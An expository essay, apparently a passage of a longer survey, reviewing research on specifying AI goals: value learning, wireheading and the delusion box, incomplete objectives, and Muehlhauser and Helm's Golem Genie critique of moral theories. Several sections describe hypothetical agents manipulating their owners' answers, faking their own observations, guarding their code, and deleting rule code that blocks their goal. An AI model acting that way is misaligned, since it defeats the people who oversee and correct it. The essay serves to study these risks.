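Suppose a household robot is 60% sure that its owner wants dinner and 40% sure that she wants a quiet kitchen. The robot cooks badly, so dinner is worth only 0.5 if she wants it, while a quiet kitchen is worth 1 if she wants that. The option she doesn't want is worth 0. Cooking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and staying quiet has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Asking her first and doing what she says has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot asks, even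 though nobody programmed it to ask questions.

The robot could also ask her a leading question, such as "Wouldn't you rather have some peace?", and she would say yes in either case. If P₂ treats every yes as proof, this plan scores 1 and the robot will prefer it. If P₂ accounts for the way the robot asked, her answer gives no information, so the probabilities stay at 60 and 40 and the plan scores 0.4. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have this incentive to steer the result, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that does not.

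Dewey's equation therefore depends, like Yudkowsky's proposal, on the designers' rule for what counts as evidence. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can deduce the preferences of an irrational agent from its behavior alone. If a woman stays home instead of visiting her sister, she may not care much for her sister, or she may care a great deal and be bad at judging whether trains will run. Her behavior fits both explanations, so a machine needs an assumption about how people make mistakes to choose between them.

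### Agents that cheat

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to replace its observations with anything it likes. They ask what four agents, which differ in what they try to maximize, would do with the box.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
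| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Produces a series it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, since its own inventions teach it nothing about the world outside the box |

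They work out how sure the reinforcement-learning agent has to be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be the probability that a box exists and r̄ the average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With an average reward of 0.5, being about 67% sure is enough.

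Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it has set its reward to the maximum and only has to protect that arrangement. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. As in their companion paper on agents that alter their own code, they mostly offer arguments instead of proofs.

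Hibbard, whose smile-based design Yudkowsky had criticized, proposed a remedy for self-delusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility depends on what the model implies about the world instead of on raw observations. An agent that wants a warm room would base its utility on the temperature in its model, so it would gain nothing by holding a match to the thermometer. The utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns its model from both. Hibbard says this kind of utility function was common for agents with ready-made models but new for agents that learn them. He cites his own earlier work on machines that recognize human emotions as a precursor.

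The remedy works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard accepts this in a short explanation, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but points out that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The choice of utility function still matters. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has an example in which utility depends on the state of the world but is highest when the agent has fixed its own reward at the maximum. Hibbard objected privately that his functions were different in spirit.

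None of this work shows that human values are complex. Dewey's equation would be just as useful if the right utility function were one line long, and Ring and Orseau's agents cheat even at very simple goals. The agents' behavior points to a separate difficulty, since a designer who knows exactly what people want can still build a machine that manipulates its own sensor readings instead of providing it.

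### Dividing ten units

The example of pleasure and achievement showed that leaving out a value does more harm when values multiply than when they add. The loss also depends on how the machine can trade one good for another. Suppose a machine has 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*. The person wants both, but the designers told the machine to maximize only *a*.

| What the result is worth | What is possible | Best result | Result of maximizing *a* |
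|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* | *a*² + *b*² = 100 | 14.1 | 10 |
| *a* × *b* | *a* + *b* = 10 | 25 | 0 |
| ln *a* + ln *b* | *a* + *b* = 10 | 3.22 | Falls without limit |

With a plain sum and a linear budget, every unit is worth the same whichever good it goes to, so leaving one good out loses nothing. If the budget is curved, so that each further unit of *a* takes more and more of *b*, leaving one good out lowers the sum by 29%. With natural logarithms, the first units of each good matter most. An even split of 10 units is worth ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22, a split of 9.9 to 0.1 is worth about −0.01, and a split of 9.99 to 0.01 is worth −2.30.

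The product and the logarithms rank every split in the same order, because ln *a* + ln *b* is the logarithm of *a* × *b*. Two people with these utility functions would make the same choice between any two certain outcomes, but they would disagree about some gambles. If they could have either 5 units of each good for certain, or a gamble with a 99% chance of 6 units of each and a 1% chance of no *b*, the person who uses the product would take the gamble and the person who uses the logarithms would refuse it. So how disastrous it is to lose a good completely depends partly on attitudes to risk, which ordinary choices may never reveal.

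In essays from 2025 about how good the future could be, Forethought's researchers treated the value of a future as something like a product of many factors, so a civilization could do well on most of them and still lose most of its potential value. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best, the product is about 35% of its maximum, and if any factor is zero, the product is zero.

The number of factors also matters. If two factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product exceeds one half about 15% of the time. With five such factors, the product exceeds one half less than once in a thousand times, though their average still does so 50% of the time. These figures assume that the factors vary independently and that each multiplies all the others. Someone who thinks that a world without art has lost only its art would reject the second assumption.

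### What happens to the attributes a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The machine is given a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising its score on that goal for as long as it can.

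If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute its goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its goal, so the state would not be final. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that a goal is not neutral towards the things it omits.

Whether the result is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is and what the person gains in exchange. The main theorem's condition for disaster is that, for every *u*, the set of possible states the person rates at *u* or better is bounded. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually lower the person's utility to any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete goal forever while the person's utility keeps returning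 to a fixed level.

A simple sum with a linear budget fails the condition if the quantities of goods can be negative, because 1,010 units of *a* and −1,000 of *b* are still worth 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, it is enough that each additional unit of budget used on an attribute adds less utility than the last. Most things people care about seem to be like this, at least over a wide range, so the theorem is relevant to real cases.

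Their example is a content recommendation platform. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and adds the four together. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best arrangement has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to optimize revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of these and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's utility rises at first and then falls.

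The theorem covers a fixed goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to get better results. One way is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example with ten units and logarithms, suppose the machine starts with 2 units of *a*, 5 of *b* and 3 to spare. If it must leave *b* unchanged, it raises *a* to 5, and the person's utility rises from 2.30 to 3.22.

The person can also revise the goal regularly so that it always mentions the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Combining regular revisions with keeping the omitted attributes unchanged leads to the best possible outcome. But somebody has to notice what the goal omits, and the machine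 must not interfere with the revisions.

### Goals that leave nothing out

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2026 that the model covers too few kinds of wrong goal. In Cross and colleagues' summary, he points out that a goal might mention every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. If the machine in the previous example instead maximized 0.99 × ln *a* + 0.01 × ln *b*, it would give weight to both goods but split the ten units 9.9 to 0.1, and the person would get −0.01. A milder error in the weights would do little harm, as with pleasure and achievement when the two were multiplied.

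Cross and colleagues study goals like these, along with other kinds of error. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world with ever greater power. A goal is catastrophic if, in the limit, pursuing it reduces human value to the lowest possible level. They ask which tests would rule out every catastrophic goal.

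Their simplest world has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which human and machine values may differ. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows even one error. For example, the machine might agree with people about every state except the worst, which it rates as perfect.

One of their examples has two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A machine that rates the crash 1 and agrees with people on the other three settings will crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a test would have to rule out an error on any of them.

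People might be less picky and rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic goal then has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one more, provided that people's ratings take at least three different values. If half of all states were perfect, a machine could be catastrophic only if its goal were wrong about more than half of all states. So in this model, fragility depends on how many states people would rate as perfect.

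In a continuous world, a catastrophic goal can pass the test no matter how strict the test is. Cross and colleagues prove this by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst possible state. The spike can be made so thin that random checks will almost never land on it, but a powerful enough optimizer will find it.

They also consider a machine that cares about every attribute people care about, but trades them off differently. A state is efficient if no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Such a machine can have a goal that leaves people at or below a given level of value exactly when some efficient state is worth no more than that to them.

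Suppose a restaurant gives an agent a budget and trains it to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A goal can increase with both and still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The agent never wastes resources, though, and it ends up somewhere on the efficient frontier. It can lose everything only if the set of possible states is unusual, with one state that is both efficient and the worst possible.

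These theorems show that some bad goals could pass the tests, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call their spiked goal "not particularly natural". Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each possible goal is. They consider assuming that simpler goals are more probable, since there is evidence that machine learning favors simple functions, but how simple a goal is depends on the choice of computer.

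Switching from one computer to another changes a string's measured complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters if the string is very long. But if a goal's probability halves with each extra bit of program, a difference of 100 bits changes the probability by a factor of about 10^30. A result about likelihood would therefore have to specify which computer best represents a real training process, and nobody knows which one does.

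Cross and colleagues recommend designs that optimize less, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. In the example with ten units and logarithms, a quantilizer that values only *a* would choose at random among the splits that give *a* at least 9 units. The result would be worth 1.25 on average, far more than a maximizer's result. But dividing the units completely at random would average 2.61, so when the goal is wrong enough, a machine that does not optimize at all can do better than one that optimizes a little.

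### How much a designer would have to say

Some recent work measures how much communication it would take to give a machine good goals. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied how many messages two perfectly rational people need to exchange to agree, if they start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. He found that the number of messages they need to come close to agreeing about a single quantity does not depend on how much they know. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an analysis based on agreement to study the limits of alignment when there are many objectives to agree on. This is closer to the practical problem than Kolmogorov complexity is, because it concerns what people and machines have to tell each other. But because the analysis starts from a list of objectives, it cannot show that human values need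 a long list.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who has true preferences over outcomes and an agent that gets an approximation of them, perhaps one it learned from people's choices. The agent knows its environment well and picks whatever policy scores highest on the approximation. They prove a lower limit, in bits, on how much information the approximation must contain about the true preferences if the outcome is to be acceptable.

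To define "acceptable", they compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network for a brain will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that optimizes an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Here, as with the machine that divided ten units at random, the danger comes from competence at the wrong task. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

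The lower limit is the product of two numbers. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among the results of optimizing an arbitrary goal. The second is 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The second number is needed because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to describe enough good ones that at least one will be.

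Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best is 1, and optimizing an arbitrary goal typically gives about 0.001. The first number is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs. Describing one such history might take terabytes, and they think the designer might need millions or billions of them.

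This result comes closer than any of the others to a formal version of the complexity claim, but much of the complexity is assumed. Marklund and colleagues start by assuming that human preferences are too complex to codify. They then assume that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so the agent would learn nothing about the next picnic from finding out that one was enjoyable. Such preferences have no short description by construction, much like a record of coin tosses.

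They relax the assumption in a second theorem, where the outcomes within each known group are equally good. The lower limit then depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance need not be higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. That is reasonable for small groups, such as histories that differ in a few lines of a log. But if a capable agent could almost always reach some large group, such as futures in which life goes on much as before, *p* would be close to 1 and the lower limit would fall to about 4 bits. So the limit depends on how much the goodness of one outcome reveals about the goodness of others. The theorem assumes an answer to that question about human values.

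The theorem also covers only goals that score outcomes, so it does not apply to an agent trained to imitate people, although such an agent would be less likely to find things people cannot. For agents that pursue outcomes, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer supplies, some approximation and some limit on optimization will do better than an agent that knows nothing, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimization when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or when they stop the training early.

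## The 2012 chapter: moral theories given to a literal, all-powerful machine

In his conference paper, Yudkowsky argued mostly against short goals that programmers think up themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm turned to the theories that moral philosophers have refined over centuries, which a machine ethicist would probably try first. They imagine an enormously powerful machine that carries out a theory exactly, and ask whether anyone would want the resulting world. For simplicity, they consider a single machine, which has a utility function over states of the world. They leave out machines modelled on the human brain, as well as reinforcement learners like those Ring and Orseau studied, which may hijack their own reward.

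### Why they say "superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm avoid the word "superintelligence" because "intelligence" has too many pleasant associations. Psychologists find that laypeople link intelligence with being clever, creative, socially competent and careful, and think it goes with being honest and reliable. These associations vary between cultures, and Chinese people, for example, tend to include modesty and perseverance. Because people feel good about intelligence, they assume that more of it brings more of every other good trait.

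AI researchers can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out to be more moral than people, partly on the evidence that people with higher IQs tend to commit less crime. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the causes of this pattern, such as how human minds and societies work, have little to do with machine intelligence.

A superoptimizer is a machine that is extremely good at reaching its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. The definition does not imply that a superoptimizer whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips will be honest, decide at some point that it has made enough, or listen to moral argument. It need not be conscious either.

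Readers who commented on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* disagreed about the new word. One planned to stop saying "superintelligence", while another thought the old term was fine. A third said that one sentence seemed to imply a machine would behave differently if it were renamed. The new word keeps readers from unknowingly ruling out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great ability can come with bad goals, but it does not prove the thesis.

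### The Golem Genie

For a long time, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge. In a simple case of this kind, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Philosophers have proposed many repairs since then, and each has met new counterexamples.

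Muehlhauser and Helm think moral theories go through a similar cycle of proposals and counterexamples. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which says people should produce as much pleasure as possible, implies they should plug themselves into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A theory based on duties may imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should not stop to save the victim of a car crash. Muehlhauser and Helm take no position on whether morality is real or what grounds it. They use the counterexamples as "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for stories that bring out an intuition.

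The chapter's own intuition pump is about an unstoppably powerful genie that visits a person and announces that it will return in fifty years. The person must then supply a consistent set of moral principles covering every possible situation. The genie will enforce those principles precisely, throughout the universe, until the end of time, with no exceptions or corrections. If the person has nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it.

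"The Singularity and Machine Ethics" calls this literal, all-powerful machine a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what it is told. In one example, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The paper also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that when people let a servant choose the means, they risk more accidents the more methods the servant has. Minsky added that explaining goals more clearly would not solve the problem, because people's goals are themselves ambiguous.

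John Danaher, an academic who writes on law and philosophy, discussed the chapter in two 2013 posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He admired the condition about the first theory that anyone tells the genie because it matches a worry about AI research, that careless or malicious developers may supply the goals if careful people do not.

Two properties make the genie dangerous:

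- **Superpower.** It can reshape reality, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that people do not expect.
- **Literalness.** It recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, and acts in ways that violate what people think of as common sense.

Literalness and extreme power would each do much less harm without the other. A reminder robot that is literal but weak might ring its alarm beside a patient who has just taken her medicine. A very powerful machine that understood what she wanted and cared about it would help her greatly. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a superoptimizer to be both literal and powerful. It might develop advanced nanotechnology, for instance, but it would not necessarily have common sense, which they describe as a set of complex psychological adaptations found in humans.

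Some early readers of the draft were not sure the genie helped. One thought that anyone who understood "superoptimizer" would not need the analogy. Another noticed that the chapter drops the genie almost immediately and tests nearly every theory on a superoptimizer instead.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

To maximize pleasure, a machine needs a definition of it. Muehlhauser and Helm try two.

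"The Singularity and Machine Ethics" draws on neuroscientists who say that pleasure is not a sensation but a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. The taste of sugar is one pattern of neural activity, and the pleasure of tasting it is another, added to the first. A machine that maximized this gloss could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply it to everything people feel. Or it could alter their brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, received as much gloss as possible.

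Under the second definition, pleasure is anything that works as a reward signal, in a human brain or a digital mind. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it could.

The chapter concludes that pleasure is not the only thing people value, because people react badly to worlds where only pleasure is maximized. One reader of the draft asked for a citation, but the published version still appeals to "our intuitive negative reaction".

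The two worlds are bad for different reasons. If pleasure is a gloss the brain adds to sensations, hedonism recommends a world of people lying in bliss, and a convinced hedonist might accept it. Anyone who recoils from that world has a reason to think hedonism leaves something out. But the trillions of tiny minds may feel nothing, and then even a hedonist would object. In that case hedonism could still be true, and the programmers would have defined pleasure badly. The second example shows that a value can be hard to specify, but not that people have many values.

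Negative utilitarianism says that people should minimize suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a superoptimizer with this goal to find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since there is no human suffering without humans. A better definition of suffering would not help, because the problem is in the theory itself. Danaher considers adding an exception that forbids killing, but that would be a rule and would have the same problems as other rules. For example, the machine might painlessly sterilize everyone and wait for humanity to die out.

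Desire satisfaction seems more promising because people can want anything. Muehlhauser and Helm require that what a person desires really happens, so tricking people into believing it has happened is not enough. Even so, they think a machine could probably score higher by rewiring people to be satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by maintaining a utopia that suited their present desires.

The first of their two reasons is that people's preferences are inconsistent. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred saving 200 out of 600 lives for certain to a gamble that might save all of them or none. When the experimenters described the certain option as letting 400 people die, most preferred the gamble. No world can satisfy both preferences, so a machine might do better to change them.

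The other reason is that people's desires conflict. If two players both want to win the same chess tournament, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, unless it rewires both so that they only want to lie down. The philosopher David Chalmers warned in 2010 against an advanced AI that fulfils people's values by changing those values.

Programmers could try to prevent this rewiring by counting only the desires that people had before the machine began. Rewiring the chess players would then count as a failure, because their original wish to win went unfulfilled. This repair, which Muehlhauser and Helm do not discuss, would leave the inconsistencies and conflicts in place and tie people to desires they might later have outgrown. Still, it shows that rewiring is a consequence of one version of the theory. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a different version, based on what people would want under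 better conditions.

### Rules outside the goals and inside them

Some machine ethicists proposed machines that follow rules. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that rules can conflict, as they do in Asimov's robot stories, and may not cover every situation. Even a single rule can be impossible to follow, for example if a machine must never harm humans but every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. In his second post, for the IEET, Danaher plays down this last problem. He thinks a true moral dilemma has no right or wrong answer, so people could not say they would have been better off if the machine had chosen differently.

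Where the programmers put the rule also matters for a superoptimizer. Suppose they add it as separate code that blocks certain actions and leave the machine's goal unchanged. If the machine could make 100 paperclips with the rule and 150 without it, its utility function would favor getting rid of the rule. Muehlhauser and Helm say the machine could delete that code or build new machines that lack it. Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill because taking it would go against his present values, but the machine has no such reason to keep a rule outside its utility function.

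Programmers could also forbid the machine to delete the rule or to build machines without it. But they would have to think of every way around the rule in advance, and the machine would be searching for any they missed. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that this approach works only if people can out-think a superoptimizer.

If the programmers put the rule inside the machine's goals, the machine has no reason to remove it, but the programmers have to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" is hard to specify because both "harm" and "humans" are ambiguous. Muehlhauser and Helm say that if harm means pain in the nervous system, problems arise like those with pleasure. For example, the machine might anaesthetize everyone.

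This treats "do not harm humans" as if it meant the much more demanding "minimize harm to humans". If a rule only limits what the machine itself does, the machine could satisfy it by doing nothing, which would be useless but hardly a catastrophe. The danger returns once the machine also has a goal, because it will look for harmful actions that the definition of harm does not cover.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm say they believe a machine that followed Kant's ethics would fail because of its literalness and superpower, but they do not work through an example.

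### Learning from cases, and the tank story

I. J. Good had suggested a bottom-up approach in 1982. He imagined giving a machine many examples of behavior that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and having it work out general theories from them.

Muehlhauser and Helm think it is unsafe to teach a superoptimizer moral principles through examples. The examples may share a coincidental pattern, and the machine would then learn the wrong principle. They also expect, as Yudkowsky does, that a very capable machine will create situations its examples didn't prepare it for.

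The chapter illustrates the danger of coincidental patterns by quoting a story that the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992. The army wanted a neural network to recognize tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a forest without tanks, photographed it again on a later day with tanks, and trained the network to tell the two sets apart. The network also did well on pictures outside its training set. As a further check, the researchers took more photographs of the same forest, and this time the network failed. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures without tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

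The first check presumably missed the problem because its pictures came from the same two days. A machine could make a similar mistake about medical ethics if it learned from the records of one hospital, where the patient had signed a form in every case that the trainers approved. It might learn that a signature makes any treatment acceptable, and further cases from the same hospital would seem to confirm this rule.

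The tank story may not be true. Yudkowsky tells it in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), his chapter in the same Springer volume, but a note says it "may be apocryphal" because he could not find a first-hand report. He adds that such failures are a major concern for people who build and test neural networks. Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, also calls the story apocryphal in his commentary following the chapter. He remembers first hearing it more than 25 years earlier and says it hardly enlightens.

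Muehlhauser and Helm quote the story without any such warning. Their argument does not depend on the story being true, since any set of examples fits more than one rule. But a story that may never have happened cannot show how often a network learns the wrong rule.

Muehlhauser and Helm draw the lesson that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. The Dreyfus brothers had drawn a different lesson, that a network must share people's common sense to generalize as people do. They thought learning from cases might work for a machine with enough common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm's lesson also leaves designers in an awkward position, because the chapter has just rejected several explicit theories.

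### How much the tests prove

Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every existing moral theory would have bad results. They list thirteen they had no room to test, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories, contractarian theories and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, that they must weigh against each other in each case. Omitting his theory is notable because the Andersons and a colleague had already written about using it in machine ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm invite readers to apply the "machine superoptimizer test" to other theories themselves.

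Danaher, writing for the IEET, gave the argument a more explicit structure. He started from what he called the Doomsday Argument. If something vastly more powerful than people has goals that undermine theirs, it will probably ruin them. A superintelligent AI would probably be that powerful and have such goals, so it would probably ruin them. The first claim seemed fairly uncontroversial to him, and he set aside whether people could confine an AI so that it had little power, which left the claim about its goals.

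Muehlhauser and Helm's opponent replies that programmers could make the AI "want what we want". Danaher thinks "we" is too vague, since some people have violent or self-destructive goals. In his version, the opponent says that programmers could easily give the AI the best available moral values or rules, and that an AI with those would not be dangerous. Danaher then reconstructs two arguments against this, keeping his numbering:

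- (8) If the best available moral values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, an AI that has them will probably bring those implications about.
- (9) The best available moral values and rules do have at least one disastrous implication when followed strictly.
- (10) So an AI with the best available moral values or rules is still likely to be dangerous.

The other argument concerns learning from cases:

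- (11) If an AI learns the wrong values from its cases, or faces situations very unlike them, the consequences will be unpredictable and potentially disastrous.
- (12) It is likely, or at least quite possible, that one of these things will happen.
- (13) So an AI that learns its values from cases is likely to have unpredictable and potentially disastrous effects.

Danaher calls premise 9 the keystone of the argument about moral theories. He thinks it is nearly impossible to prove for every theory, and Muehlhauser and Helm would not want to, because they hope that one family of theories will succeed. He accepts that showing it for a representative sample is enough to make the opponent look naive.

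But philosophers' counterexamples do not all support premise 9 equally well. A machine that drove past a car crash to keep a lunch appointment would behave badly, but it would not ruin the world, and such cases come up only when a promise and an accident happen to coincide. A machine that maximizes pleasure searches for the most extreme way to produce it, so it seeks out the very cases that count against the theory. The counterexamples are therefore much stronger evidence against giving a machine something to maximize than against giving it duties.

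Danaher also wonders whether Muehlhauser and Helm set too high a standard. Philosophers often reject a theory because it fails in some far-fetched case, and people who worry about AI seem to reject any design that they cannot show to be safe in every possible case. He leaves the question open, but he can see a reason to demand this of AI designs, since a vastly powerful AI might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible situation.

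Premise 8 is just as important because it contains the assumption that the machine is literal. In his second IEET post, Danaher says he does not know enough about AI programming to judge this. He mentions Alexander Kruel, a critic of the Singularity Institute, who argued that people worried about AI risk ignore how programmers work. Danaher infers that developers might abandon an AI that followed rules in bizarre ways. That would help if the bizarre behavior appeared while the machine was still weak enough to stop.

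### Would the machine know better?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, agreed with the Singularity Institute that an intelligence explosion was probable, and defended that view with Goertzel in the same Springer volume. But he thought the stories about literal-minded machines were incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks Muehlhauser's example of a superintelligence that is supposed to make people happy and rewires them to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says that if a person proposed this, most people would question that person's sanity.

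Loosemore's objection is about consistency rather than kindness. A superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short, so it would know that it can reach bad conclusions. If its programmers told it that the jar plan came from a design error, it would have overwhelming evidence that they were right. It could go ahead only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He quotes the definition of the Golem Genie's literalness as an example.

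Loosemore thinks the mistake comes from imagining an AI as a logic engine with a few explicit goals. He prefers designs in which a very large number of weak constraints influence every decision, as he believes they do in human brains. If someone built the logical kind, he expects it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence once would probably have done so throughout its development, and so never have become superintelligent.

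Loosemore had made the objection before, and Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, answered it there in 2013. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, perhaps better than they did themselves. But he argued that this understanding would be part of its picture of the world and separate from its goals, so a genie could know exactly what someone meant by a wish without caring.

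Suppose the programmers wanted people to be happy but wrote a goal that counts reward signals, and the machine is 99% sure that they meant happiness. Filling the galaxy with tiny minds scores 1 on the goal they wrote and 0 on the goal they meant, while helping people to flourish scores 0.01 and 1.

| | Tiny minds | Flourishing people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that maximizes the goal as written | 1 | 0.01 |
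| Machine that maximizes whatever the programmers probably meant | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The machine that maximizes the written goal chooses the tiny minds, and would do so even if it were certain the programmers didn't want this, because it evaluates plans only by the written goal. The other machine resembles Daniel Dewey's value learner, which tries to learn the right utility function. This machine takes the programmers' protest as evidence about its goal and changes its plan.

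A machine can therefore doubt its own reasoning without doubting its goal. It may carefully check whether its nanotechnology will work and whether it has counted the signals correctly. The jar plan, which Loosemore says the machine should recognize as mistaken, is a mistake only relative to what the programmers wanted.

A commenter on Loosemore's longer version made the same point with an imaginary piece of code, B001, which the programmers believe describes benevolence. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would switch to something else, B002, if it realized that people would prefer that. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the standard view, and that his paper was about the mismatch between the code and the ordinary meaning of benevolence, but he did not say what would make the machine switch.

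Loosemore had a fair complaint about his opponents' wording. In the passage about the jars, Muehlhauser describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". If the machine really had benevolent motives, putting people in jars against their will would be a mistake by its own standards, and it should listen when they object. Another commenter who disagreed with Loosemore accepted that "benevolence" was the wrong word for a machine that only maximizes happiness.

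Muehlhauser and Helm's definition of literalness is open to a similar complaint. They say the genie "recognizes only precise specifications", which suggests it cannot understand vaguer ones, though any superintelligence could. They need to assume only that the machine pursues its goal as written, however well it understands what people meant.

Loosemore and Bensinger also disagreed about whether programmers could easily make a machine care about what people mean. Loosemore thought they could add checking code that compares each plan with their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that the machine might rewire the programmers so that they approved, and Loosemore asked why it would not check with them before doing that. A machine whose goals really included asking first would have to do so, but programmers would still have to specify what counts as asking and what counts as an honest answer.

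Bensinger replied that programmers have to give the machine its goals while it is still too simple to understand instructions such as "be friendly", so they cannot get help from the superintelligence it will later become. By the time the machine understands what they meant, it will already have its goals and no reason to change them. He also suspected that teaching a machine to understand human sentences could be as hard as describing human values directly.

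Bensinger's argument about timing assumes that goals come first and understanding later. Developers of large language models now work largely in the opposite order. A model learns much of the ordinary meaning of words such as "harm" and "friendly" from a vast amount of text, and further training, which can use the model's own understanding of written principles, then shapes how it behaves. This removes much of the difficulty he saw in getting a machine to understand people before it becomes dangerous, but it does not settle whether the training makes the model care about what people mean.

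## The neuroscience of valuation as evidence

Thought experiments like the Golem Genie rely on readers disliking an imagined world. Muehlhauser and Helm thought cognitive science might offer stronger evidence that human values are hard to specify. They discuss how poorly people know their own desires, then what sways moral judgments, then how the brain assigns value to options. Some of the studies they cite have not held up well. The rest support a narrower conclusion than theirs, because a value that people cannot report, or that the brain stores in a messy way, may still be easy to describe.
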